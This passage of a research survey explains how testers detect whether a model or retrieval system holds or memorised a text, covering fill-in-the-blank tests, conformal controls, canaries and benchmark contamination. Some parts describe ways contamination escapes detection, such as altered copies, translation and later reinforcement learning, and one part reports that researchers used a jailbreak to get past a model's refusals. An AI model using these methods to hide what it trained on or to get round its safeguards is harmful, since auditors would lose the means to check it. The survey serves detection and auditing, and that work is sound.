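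When Mirabel flags a query, it removes the matching document from the search results and lets the system answer from the rest. The system then responds much as it would if the document were not in the store. In tests on three collections, Mirabel caught at least 99% of the mask-based queries about documents in the store. It reduced the mask-based test's average accuracy from 86.5% to 58.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

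Differential privacy, applied here by adding noise to the system's answers, lowered the advantage further, to 1.6 points, but it also made the answers much less accurate. On a set of trivia questions, with five retrieved documents, it reduced the share of responses containing the correct answer from 73.0% to 25.5%. Mirabel reduced it only to 70.0%.

Mirabel also hides documents from people with ordinary questions. On two of the three collections, about a quarter of the queries it flagged were not attempts to test a member. Nguyen and colleagues found false-positive rates as high as 88% when they tested it themselves. An ordinary query can closely match one document, for example when someone pastes in a paragraph and asks for the rest of the article.

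The defence works equally well against a publisher looking for its own articles. A negative result from a mask-based test is weak evidence that a document is absent, because the operator may be using the defence to hide it.

### What a model can restore without the document

To interpret a high score, the tester needs to know how many hidden words the model would restore from the visible text alone. Two studies of missing text show how much this baseline can vary.

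In *What am I missing here?*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) removed a whole sentence from each of 400 short stories, 400 recipes and 400 Wikipedia articles, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to restore it. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share in any order, and BLEU, which also counts shared sequences of words. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

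ROUGE-1 scores were between 0.19 and 0.25 for stories and Wikipedia articles and between 0.30 and 0.36 for recipes, where the order of the steps provides strong clues to the missing sentence. Average BLEU scores never exceeded 0.11. Sentences in the middle of a document were the easiest to restore and final sentences the hardest, as expected if the models use the text on both sides.

The fills were often as plausible as the originals. In a blind comparison of 50 fills by each model for each kind of text, the annotator had no preference in 64% to 76% of the cases from stories and Wikipedia. This is only a rough indication, because the annotator was one of the researchers. But it illustrates why a tester should compare the wording as well as the meaning, since a sentence that fits the gap may have nothing to do with the one that was removed.

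Wyatt and colleagues think the models had probably trained on these collections, which would make the scores too high as a measure of inference. There is also no human baseline to show how hard the task is. Still, the low scores suggest that a model will hardly ever restore a long, distinctive sentence word for word unless it has the document or has memorized it. A RAG system that restores several such sentences almost certainly has the document or a memory of it.

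Short gaps can be far easier to fill. *Can MLLMs "Read" What is Missing?* (Guo, Huang and Fang, 2026) introduced MMTR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,771 items. Each item is one or more images of documents, web pages, charts or other material with some of the text covered, and a model has to restore that text from what is still visible. People chose the gaps so that the rest of the item would determine a single correct answer. The newly collected papers and web pages all date from after June 2025.

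Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 41.9 out of 100. It scored 64.2 on short items such as years and names, where the score depends mostly on exact matches, and 31.9 on paragraphs, where it depends on meaning and factual accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, scored 7.9 on the short items. Reasoning before answering raised the short-item score of the largest Qwen3.5 model from 31.9 to 48.4.

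Guo and colleagues chose gaps that a model could fill from context, while Liu and colleagues looked for words that it could not. Their baselines, about 64% for the best model on short items and 20% for words in medical conversations, therefore come from opposite ways of choosing what to hide. A stronger model may also restore more of the words that GPT-2 XL predicts poorly, so a tester should measure the baseline with the model that the system uses.

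The baseline has a large effect on the false-positive rate. Suppose a tester hides ten words and flags a document if the system restores at least six. If the model has a 20% chance of guessing each word without the document, and the guesses are independent, the test wrongly flags 0.6% of non-members. If the chance is 60%, it wrongly flags 63% of them. In practice the guesses are not independent, because information about a document's subject makes many of its words easier to guess. The model will therefore restore many words in some non-members even when the average is low.

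## Controls and thresholds that turn matches into evidence

A tester who hides several words in each passage needs to decide how many correct fills are too many to attribute to guessing. Suppose a model guesses each hidden word correctly 10% of the time in passages it has never seen. The tester hides five words per passage and flags a passage if the model restores at least two of them. If the guesses are independent, the model restores none of the words with probability 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, and exactly one with probability 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 32.8%. The remaining 8.1% is the false-positive rate, the share of unseen passages that the tester would wrongly flag.

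A stricter rule may not solve the problem, because guesses within a passage are rarely independent. Suppose the model recognises the subject of one unseen passage in ten and correctly guesses 55% of the hidden words there, but 5% in the others. Its average is still 10%. The table compares the false-positive rates.

| Correct fills required | Independent guesses | Uneven guesses, same average |
|---|---|---|
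| At least 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.6% |

The strictest rule now raises more than fifty times as many false alarms as the simple calculation predicts. In the extreme case, all five gaps hide the same name. The model then guesses either all of them correctly or none, and no rule can bring the false-positive rate below 10%. The average guessing rate is therefore not enough to set a threshold. The tester has to run the test on whole unseen passages and see how the model scores.

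### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a conformal test, a statistical method that ranks a new case among reference cases. The tester gives each passage a score, such as the number of correct fills or the probability of the original text, and scores N matched controls in exactly the same way. The p-value of a passage *s* is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

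The added 1 counts the passage itself. If *s* is a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 texts, so its p-value is 5% or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores. The blanks within a passage don't need to be independent, because each passage has only one score.

For a false-positive rate of α with N controls, the tester calculates K = α(N + 1), rounded down, and uses the K-th highest control score as the threshold. A passage must score strictly higher to count as evidence. With 199 controls and a rate of 5%, K is 10.

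Suppose each passage has 20 blanks. The model restores at least eight words in four of the 199 controls and exactly seven in another seven controls. The tenth-highest control score is seven, so the tester flags only passages with eight or more correct fills. A passage with eight has a p-value of (1 + 4) / 200, or 2.5%. A passage with seven has a p-value of (1 + 11) / 200, or 6%, so it is not flagged. Controls that tie with the tested passage count against it, which makes false alarms rarer but misses some members.

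The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With N controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1 / (N + 1), which is 0.5% for 199 controls. A tester who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each and had it continue by greedy decoding.

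The model restored the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the members. The false-positive rate on the controls was 1.84%, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent successes. With 50-token endings, the model restored only 0.74% of the members, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. The 0.04% rate comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before 2024.

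The researchers also calculated the probability of each ending and set a threshold for each length that gave a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The threshold for 10-token endings was 0.95, because some unseen endings of that length are nearly certain. For 50-token endings it was 0.0000089. The share of members above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate, was 1.06% for 10-token endings and 2.64% for 50-token endings. The longer endings therefore gave evidence of memorisation for more passages, even though the model reproduced far fewer of those endings.

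In a further test, the model restored the next single token for 65% of members and 58% of controls. The tokens were not chosen for difficulty and many were easy, so a test that hides surprising words would have a much lower guessing rate. But the result shows that one correct word is weak evidence of membership when the tester has not chosen it carefully.

### A census of whole books

Lawyers and publishers often want to know how much of a particular book a model has memorised. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues used a different comparison, which they call a census. They paired each of four books from the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a book that the same author published after the data's cutoff date. The control for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, was *The Secret of Secrets* (2025). They moved a 100-token window through each book and calculated the probability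 that the 70-billion-parameter model would continue the first 50 tokens of the window with exactly the next 50.

Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so the researchers could not treat them as separate controls or calculate a p-value. Instead, they set each threshold by rounding the highest score in the control book up to the next power of ten. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Windows above the threshold covered 68.5% of Brown's novel, 53.3% of Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

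A threshold based on one control book may be too low, since another book by the same author might contain a more predictable passage. However, the results do not depend much on the exact threshold. When the researchers made it 100,000 times higher, the windows above it still covered 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4% of the three books.

Users could extract only a small part of this text. If a passage has probability *p* on each attempt, it appears at least once in *n* attempts with probability

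1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

so a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. For a passage at 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to obtain 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues want to reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the comparison with controls and also appears within a realistic number of attempts.

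Search can sometimes extract text with less compute than random sampling. A search procedure that uses about as much compute as 20 samples recovered 10.4% of the novel exactly, including some text that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed.

### Applying the test to blanks

Short blanks might reveal some of the memorised text that nobody could extract as long passages. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage is an average of about 0.38 per token, so a model could often restore a single hidden word. Cooper and colleagues tested only continuations of a prefix, but their proof allows any score that the tester fixes in advance, so applying the test to blanks would be a natural extension.

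The tester would use the same selection rule, word-hiding program and prompt for suspected members and controls. Each passage's score would be the number of correct fills, or the total log-probability of the hidden words if available. For a document store, the controls would be similar documents that cannot be in the store. The tester would set the threshold from their scores rather than choose the value that gives the best F1 score.

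One blank per text is not enough for such a test. In the experiment by Janicki and colleagues, GPT-4o restored the one hidden name in half of the roughly 100 papers published after its training data ended. If those papers served as controls, a correct fill in another paper would have a p-value of about 0.5.

A test of a claim about a whole book should treat the book as one case, because its passages resemble one another. The tester could count the names the model restores in 100 passages of the book, then do the same for each of 19 comparable novels the model cannot have seen. If the tested book scored higher than all 19, its p-value would be 1/20, or 5%. The 2023 name cloze had no such comparison, and Cooper and colleagues include it among studies that claim extraction from short matches without testing comparable texts that were not in the training data.

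### How common is the hidden text?

Sometimes there are no good controls. For example, Cooper and colleagues point out that there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use for comparison. They suggest using a broader set of unseen texts, such as other mysteries, and stating clearly what the comparison was.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, do without unseen texts. They compare the probability of a span *h* after its own prefix *a* with its average probability after unrelated prefixes q₁, q₂, … taken at random from the training data:

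ratio = P(h | a) / P(h), where P(h) ≈ (1/c) × Σ P(h | qᵢ).

They used c = 5,000 prefixes. The ratio is low when a name such as "John Doe" is likely after "The murder was committed by" only because it is common everywhere.

A text counts as memorised under this method if it passes two thresholds. Its probability after its own prefix must exceed 1% for a four-token name, or 0.01% for a 50-token passage. Its ratio must also exceed the average for a set of stock texts, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", which the researchers split in half to give a prefix and an ending.

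On the largest OPT and LLaMA models, 55% to 90% of the texts that passed the first threshold failed the second. Even among passages that occur only once in the training data, around 40% of those that passed the first threshold failed the second. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of memorisation includes many texts that are merely common.

The ratio corrects for common answers but not for prefixes that make the answer easy to predict. Suppose a model gives "flowers" a probability of 0.9 after a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies, and 0.0001 after a random prefix. The ratio is 9,000, although the model could predict the word from the sentence's meaning without having memorized the text. Testing it on similar sentences absent from its training data would show this, because it would do just as well on them.

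Some of the published ratios are also implausibly low. "Leon Jaworski", a Watergate prosecutor, scored 3.0 after a prefix ending in "special prosecutor". If the name passed the 1% threshold, a ratio of 3 would mean the model gives it a probability of at least 0.3% after a random piece of web text. That probability is implausibly high, so the scores may be on a different scale from the formula.

Tiwari and colleagues checked their ratio against a more direct measure. They trained small GPT-2 models with and without each of 50 texts and measured how much the probability of each text changed. That change had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratio. They recommend the ratio for ranking texts and note that its threshold does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

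### Canaries

A tester who can add text to the training data can choose an answer that is impossible to guess. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced "canaries", random sequences that a tester plants in the data and looks for afterwards. In one experiment, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on it. Given the beginning of the sentence and the first three digits, the model supplied the rest of the number.

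To measure weaker memorisation, they rank the planted sequence among all the sequences they could have planted instead. If R is the set of possibilities, then

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank.

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the model gives the planted code the highest probability, its rank is 1 and its exposure is 13.29 bits, the maximum. At rank 100, the exposure is 6.64 bits. A model that had memorised nothing would have exactly a 1% chance of ranking the code in the top 100, because the tester chose the code at random.

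This is the conformal test in another form. The controls are the 9,999 codes that the tester did not choose, and the exposure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the p-value. The controls match the planted code perfectly because the tester chose it at random from the same set.

A model can rank a sequence above all the alternatives and still be unlikely to write it. Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" in the training data of a small model. The planted number ranked first among all nine-digit numbers, with an exposure of almost 30 bits. The second-ranked number differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely. Yet the whole planted sentence had a surprisal of 14.63 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 25,000.

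Random tokens are even simpler to use in a test with blanks. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses canaries of 60 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of about 260,000. If a tester hid one of those tokens, its neighbours would give no clue, and a model with no memory of the sequence would have about a 1 in 260,000 chance of restoring it. Reddy and Karmakar's random-word baseline, which was badly wrong for words in exam questions, would be the right kind here.

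Canaries are less useful for estimating how much ordinary text a model has memorised. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI by further training models on pairs of inputs and desired replies. In one experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. Each canary was a question whose desired reply also contained a customer's name and a four-digit code.

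During training, the input also contained the code for some canaries, while for others the researchers redacted it. In testing, they redacted it from every input. The canaries with redacted training inputs reached a median exposure of 13.29, the maximum, after 16 appearances in training. Those with the code in the input stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, close to the 1 bit expected by chance. For these canaries, the model had learned to copy the code from the input, and when the researchers put a different code there, it always wrote that one.

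A canary's exposure also depends on when it appears in training and how often other canaries appear. With a constant learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training), canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they appeared in the first fifth of training and 13.29 if they appeared in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell towards the end, as it often does in practice, late canaries had a median exposure of only 1.32. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all canaries appeared equally often, and 13.29 when the researchers included others that appeared more often. A developer who finds that a model has not memorised one set of canaries therefore can't assume that private records are safe.

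### Planted test questions

Developers can also plant real benchmark questions in the training data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose doing this to correct inflated test scores in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. A developer would pick some questions at random, add them to the training data a known number of times, and keep others out. The developer would then use the results on both groups to interpret the model's behaviour on questions that may or may not have been in the training data.

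Choosing at random which questions the model sees in training provides a much better control than writing paraphrases or new questions afterwards. Rewritten or new questions can be easier, longer or clearer than the originals, and such differences affect the score.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on the Hubble models, which come in pairs. The two models in a pair had the same training, except that one also received questions from five benchmarks, each repeated between 1 and 256 times. They scored questions by the probabilities of their least expected tokens. On MMLU, these scores separated planted from unplanted questions almost perfectly at 64 or more copies (AUC 1.00). The AUC was 0.79 at 16 copies and 0.56 at one copy, only slightly better than chance.

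The researchers next converted the score into a probability that the model saw the question in training. In the heavily contaminated case, ten planted questions were enough to calibrate this conversion, because it has only two adjustable numbers. They then used another language model to estimate how likely the tested model would be to answer correctly without having seen the question, and combined the two probabilities.

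Suppose the model answers a question correctly, the probability of contamination is 80%, and the chance of a correct answer without contamination is 40%. The question then counts as

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52

of a correct answer. In simulated MMLU tests with 30% of the questions heavily contaminated, the typical error of the uncorrected score was 13.1 percentage points, and this correction reduced it to 1.8. When the questions had appeared only once, correcting made the result slightly worse, but there was also little to correct. The correction worked less well when the contaminated questions were the hard ones, where it reduced the error only from 29.2 to 15.4 points.

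Wei and colleagues used token probabilities, but a developer could calibrate the number of correct fills in a fill-in-the-blank test the same way. The main obstacle is that only the developer can plant questions. Their experiments also covered only exact copies, whereas real contamination often involves paraphrases.

### How controls fail

Outsiders usually have to use texts published after a model's training data ended as controls. These texts differ from older ones in more than membership, because they mention new people, events and products. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a strict standard that someone who sees only the texts should be unable to tell which group each came from. WikiMIA, the collection of old and new Wikipedia excerpts, fails this standard because programs that read the excerpts can separate the two groups well without querying the language model.

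If new texts are harder to guess, the controls score too low and the threshold is too lenient, so a text can pass without the model having memorised it. This could also affect the Wikipedia results, since all the controls came from 2024 and all the members from earlier years. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the risk. The short gap between the two groups probably limits it. A good check would be to test whether a program can tell the groups apart by their text alone.

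Braun describes three better sources of controls. The best is a random split before training, as with planted questions. The second is a new set of texts written to match the old one. The mathematics problems in GSM1k, for example, were matched to those in GSM8K by the share of people who could solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. The third is the part of a text collection that the developers held back from training, although in some collections this part differs in date from the rest. Cross-family calibration avoids differences between texts by giving the same text to other models, but those models may have memorised it too.

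A new book can also quote older texts. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the 2025 control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes the earlier novel. Llama has probably memorised those lines, so leaving them in would have set the threshold very high. Cooper and colleagues removed passages from a control book only if they found the text in an earlier source and a person verified the match. Without this condition, a tester could make almost any book pass by dropping the highest-scoring controls.

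On Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues found old text in 12 of the 5,000 controls. Removing these 12 raised the estimated share of memorised 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest threshold. Contaminated controls lead to underestimates of memorisation, although date shifts tend to cause overestimates. Cooper and colleagues suspect that unnoticed near-copies also explain some reports of models completing text they had never trained on.

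A tester can invalidate good controls by adjusting the test after seeing the results. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same passage, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and reports only the one that flags it. If the results were independent, at least one prompt would flag a passage the model had never seen 64% of the time. The tester should choose the prompt, the hidden words and the false-positive rate on separate texts before scoring the ones in question.

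Uncertainty in the baseline matters too. Braun looked for traces of contamination in models' internal activations and subtracted a baseline to remove differences between the texts. One result's p-value was 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence, but it rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for variation in the baseline.

### What the guarantee covers

The conformal test limits how often a tester wrongly flags a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls. The limit applies to the average false-positive rate over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 199 controls and a 5% limit, the true rate for one particular set will usually be between 2.5% and 8.5%. With more controls, it will usually be closer to 5%.

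The limit also applies to each passage separately. Someone who tests 1,000 unseen passages at 5% should expect about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the tester could divide 5% by the number of passages and use the result as the threshold for each. But with 5,000 controls, this works for at most 250 passages.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common alternative that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged passages. The tester sorts the J p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one no greater than 5% / J times its position in the list, and flags every passage up to that point. Counts of correct fills often tie, so the tester would need to break ties at random for the known proof to apply.

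The test does not limit how many members it misses. The fourth book in the census, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, was in Llama's training data like the other three. Only one of its windows scored above the threshold, and the rest of its scores were almost the same as those of a novel Finder published in 2025. A tester who did not know what was in the training data would have found no good evidence that the model had seen the book.

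## Correct answers without memorisation and memorisation without correct answers

A well-controlled test can show that a model has memorised a text, but not that the exact text was in the training data. A model can be trained on a whole book and show almost no sign of it, as happened with Llama and *Killer Instinct*. In several recent experiments, researchers controlled the training data, so they could check how closely correct answers depend on training on a text.

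### Completing deleted text

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and the same architecture as GPT-2. To find what it had memorised, they gave it 25 of the first 50 tokens of every training document and collected the roughly 152,000 sequences for which it produced the other 25 exactly. They then removed every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

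The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. When the researchers used a stricter rule, removing every stretch of 50 tokens that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the new model completed only about 1%. But this removed 31% of the training data, so few developers would want to do it.

One of the deleted sequences came from a genealogy website and opens with a question about where the Irish McSweeney family came from. The model correctly continued with questions about the family's crest and coat of arms. Another deleted sequence contains the same questions about the English Ragsdale family. A model that has seen many such pages can learn the template and copy the surname from the prompt. The sequences that survived the strictest deletion were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

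Liu and colleagues searched the training data for close matches to a random selection of the sequences that the new model completed, and found near-copies of every one. They saw no case where the model produced a distinctive text without a similar text or an obvious pattern to work from. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo 2 with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model completed 74.4% of the sequences they tested, although none appeared word for word in its training data.

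Liu and colleagues also tried to make models learn a text without ever showing it to them. They chose recent texts, including a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a blog post about a quantum chip, and trained models on as many as 2,000 altered copies of each. One method replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, choosing different tokens to replace in each copy. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then reproduce one of the original texts exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked well, but cutting the text into chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed.

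### How close is a near-copy?

Cooper and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues treated the deleted sequences as non-members without removing the near-copies. A model trained on a near-copy has been trained on the content, so Cooper and colleagues count the sequence as a member and the completion as memorisation. This is a convincing explanation for most of the 40%, and fits what Liu and colleagues found in their own search. The two groups also disagree less than it may seem, since the slides for a talk on the work, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025), include a draft page that still describes a completion as strong evidence of membership.

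The objection doesn't help anyone who needs to know which copy the model learned from. Liu's slides describe a writer, Paul, who gets a model to complete his article, then obtains the training data and searches it for the article. He might find nothing, because the developer used a site that had reprinted the article with small changes. The completion is good evidence that the model learned his words, but not that the developer copied them from his website.

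It is also unclear how similar two texts must be to count as near-copies. Cooper and colleagues leave this to the tester, who chooses a measure of difference and a limit. If the limit is loose enough for the McSweeney and Ragsdale pages to count as near-copies, a model could be said to have memorised the McSweeney page without having seen it. The choice matters most in a fill-in-the-blank test, because a near-copy may differ from the original in the word the tester hid.

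The altered copies are harder to explain as near-copies. Each differs from the original in half of its tokens, whereas Cooper and colleagues allowed at most five differences in 50 tokens when looking for near-exact extraction from books. By that standard, the original text is a non-member, even though the altered copies together contain all of it. Such copies are unlikely to arise by accident, since making them requires the original. But a dishonest developer could train on a benchmark this way and truthfully report that no long phrase from it appears in the training data. A completion test might reveal contamination that a search of the data would miss.

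### The same novel in ten languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but keeps its content. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) used it to test how much models know about novels beyond their exact wording. They matched passages from 20 English novels with published translations in Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They also machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba, Tahitian and Maithili, in which they could find no published translation of any of the books.

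The models had to name the book and its author from a complete passage, or restore a character's name in a passage with no other characters' names. The researchers balanced the names within each book because they thought the passages used in 2023 had too many easy answers, such as "Alice". The table shows GPT-4o's results in percent.

| Language of the passage | Named the book and author | Restored the character's name |
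|---|---|---|
| English original | 92.3 | 38.6 |
| Published translations | 83.4 | 19.7 |
| New machine translations | 69.4 | 6.3 |

GPT-4o could not have trained on the new translations, so when it recognised them, it relied on what it had learned from other texts. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as recall of memorised content across languages, which is broadly true, but the model could have recalled either the passage or general facts about the novel.

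General knowledge is usually enough to name the book. A translation normally keeps the characters' names, so a reader who sees "Gatsby" and "Daisy" in a Yoruba paragraph can name the novel without understanding the rest. When the researchers hid the character's name, the models' average score on the new translations fell from 36.5% to 6.7%. On the English text, their score fell from 63.8% to 33.6%, so the English wording helped the models recognise a book even without the name.

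Restoring a name is harder. A score of 6.3% is low but probably not all luck, because the models scored close to zero on novels published in 2024, which they had presumably not seen. This comparison can't separate memory of a passage from knowledge of a work, because the models had presumably not seen study guides to the new novels either. A model that recognises a scene in a famous novel from its plot can supply the main character's name without remembering the passage, in any language it reads.

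The difference between English and the other languages is better evidence that models have memorised wording. The scene and the missing name are the same in each version, so knowledge of the plot should help equally if the model is equally good at each language. GPT-4o is surely better at English than Tahitian, which must explain some of the gap. This is much less of a problem for Spanish, but the published 19.7% combines Spanish with Turkish and Vietnamese.

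Shuffling the words of the English passages lowered the models' name cloze scores by up to 11.7 percentage points. The drop is consistent with the models having memorised the original word order, but shuffled text is also harder to understand. A better test would hide names in newly written English retellings of the same scenes. If a model restored as many names in the retellings as in the original passages, it would be drawing on knowledge of the story.

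### Contamination without a visible effect on the output

A model can also learn from a text without giving the right answer when tested on it. If training raises the probability of a hidden word from 0.05 to 0.30 but another word has 0.40, greedy decoding still gives the wrong word. A tester with access to the probabilities could detect the change.

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, found a similar problem with a test that uses only a model's output and has no blanks to fill. The model answers a question once by greedy decoding and 50 times by random sampling, and the test counts how many of the 50 answers are almost the same as the first. A model that has memorised the answer should keep repeating it.

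Sela further trained Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters on data that included 100 GSM8K problems with their solutions, and used another 100 problems as controls. The training either changed the entire model or used LoRA with a small or large number of added parameters. The table shows how accurately two tests distinguished the included problems from the controls on the largest model after three passes over the data, where guessing would score 50%. The second test flags problems on which the model has low perplexity.

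| Training | Copies of each problem | Repeated outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LoRA | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| Small LoRA | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| Large LoRA | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Large LoRA | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| Whole model | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Whole model | 10 | 96% | 100% |

With one copy of each problem, the repeated outputs did not separate the groups, even where perplexity separated them perfectly. On MATH, a collection of competition problems with longer solutions, the output test scored 51% with ten copies and full training, compared with 98% for perplexity. Changing the output test's settings did not help with the small LoRA.

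Some of the smaller differences may be luck. Sela used the best threshold for each test, which can push a useless test a few points above 50% on a sample of 200 problems. This could explain the 58% but not the 100%. The models are also tiny by current standards, and larger models memorise more. A fill-in-the-blank test might do better than the test Sela used, since the model has to produce only a few words instead of the same long answer many times. But it is also based only on the words that the model writes, so it can miss changes in probability too.

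Failing to detect contamination matters less if the model has forgotten it. Bordt and Pawelczyk added benchmark questions with their correct answers to the training data of their OLMo 2 model. By the end of training, questions that appeared four times had raised its score on them by only about one percentage point, while those that appeared 144 times had raised it by 19 points. A test that misses the questions that appeared four times misses very little that would affect the benchmark score.

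### Contamination through translation

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, looked for contamination that raises a score without showing up in the usual tests. They trained four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions, along with a fixed set of English questions, and then tested them in English. The table shows how each model's English MMLU score changed with the share of the test questions it had seen in Arabic.

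| Model | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |

The researchers then gave the models TS-Guessing in English. The models hardly ever restored the hidden wrong options, with average ROUGE-L scores of at most 0.13. Translation would have this effect because a model that remembers an option in Arabic has to translate it back and may not reproduce the exact wording, giving "a rise in supply" instead of "an increase in supply".

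Abbas and colleagues also reordered the answer options and checked whether a model still gave the old position. After seeing half of the questions in Arabic, Llama gave the old position 64% of the time, versus 25% expected by chance. None of the other three models showed a consistent sign of contamination. Min-K%++, a test based on token probabilities, did no better than chance on any of the four models, so access to probabilities does not always make contamination detectable.

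The idea is plausible, but the rising scores are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Models that saw more Arabic questions also trained for longer, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, which may have helped them in other ways. Llama gained 4.9 points when it saw only a tenth of the questions. If memory of those questions were the only cause, it would have had to correct almost three quarters of its mistakes on them. Yet when it saw every question, it corrected only about 15% of its mistakes. Much of the 4.9-point gain must therefore have another cause, such as practice with the multiple-choice format.

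The low TS-Guessing scores also have more than one possible cause. Mistral gave the old position at most 2.5% of the time, far below the 25% that random choices would produce, so it was probably not answering in the expected form. Training the same models on the English test questions would have shown whether the test works on them. In 2023, TS-Guessing detected such training very clearly in ChatGPT.

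Abbas and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers across languages instead. After training on all the Arabic questions, Gemma chose the same option in English, Arabic and French 85% of the time, up from 27%, but its English accuracy was still only 28%. A model that mostly picks the same letter would be just as consistent, and they rightly avoid calling the method a test of membership in the training data.

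### Later training, refusals and filters

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and a later stage can hide what happened in an earlier one, as the audit of MATH-500 suggested for DeepSeek's distilled models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers contaminated a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters with test questions from mathematics competitions. LiRA, a membership test based on the probability the model assigns to a text, then had an average AUC of 0.91. After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, its AUC was close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks rose.

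The researchers did not try fill-in-the-blank tests on this model. But LiRA uses more information than such tests do, so contamination that LiRA misses will probably be hard to detect from a model's written answers alone. In Sela's experiment, however, a tester with access to the model's probabilities could have found the contamination.

Test questions can also enter the training data during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nearly all detection methods were designed for earlier training stages, where the model learns to predict the training text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's answers instead, so a model could become much better at answering a leaked question without becoming better at restoring a missing word in it.

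Sometimes a model could produce a memorised text but does not. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Janicki and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini refused to continue a passage word for word and offered a summary instead, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to continue it. To run the test, they had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around such restrictions.

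With an output filter, the model writes the text as usual, but a separate program compares it with protected documents and blocks any match before the user sees it. A filter that looks for long matches would stop a paragraph from a novel but let a single hidden name through, so a name cloze might work where a request for the next page fails. The tester should count blocked answers and refusals separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, a model that refuses every request looks the same as one that has memorised nothing.

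### Four tests on six models

Janicki and colleagues compared four tests that use only a model's written answers, on six models released in 2023 and 2024. In the name cloze, the model had to fill in a single hidden name, and in prefix completion, it had to write the rest of a passage. In DE-COP, it had to pick the original passage from a list that also contained three paraphrases. In the fourth test, which was new, the model ranked an original passage, a paraphrase and an unrelated passage by how likely each was to appear in a named document.

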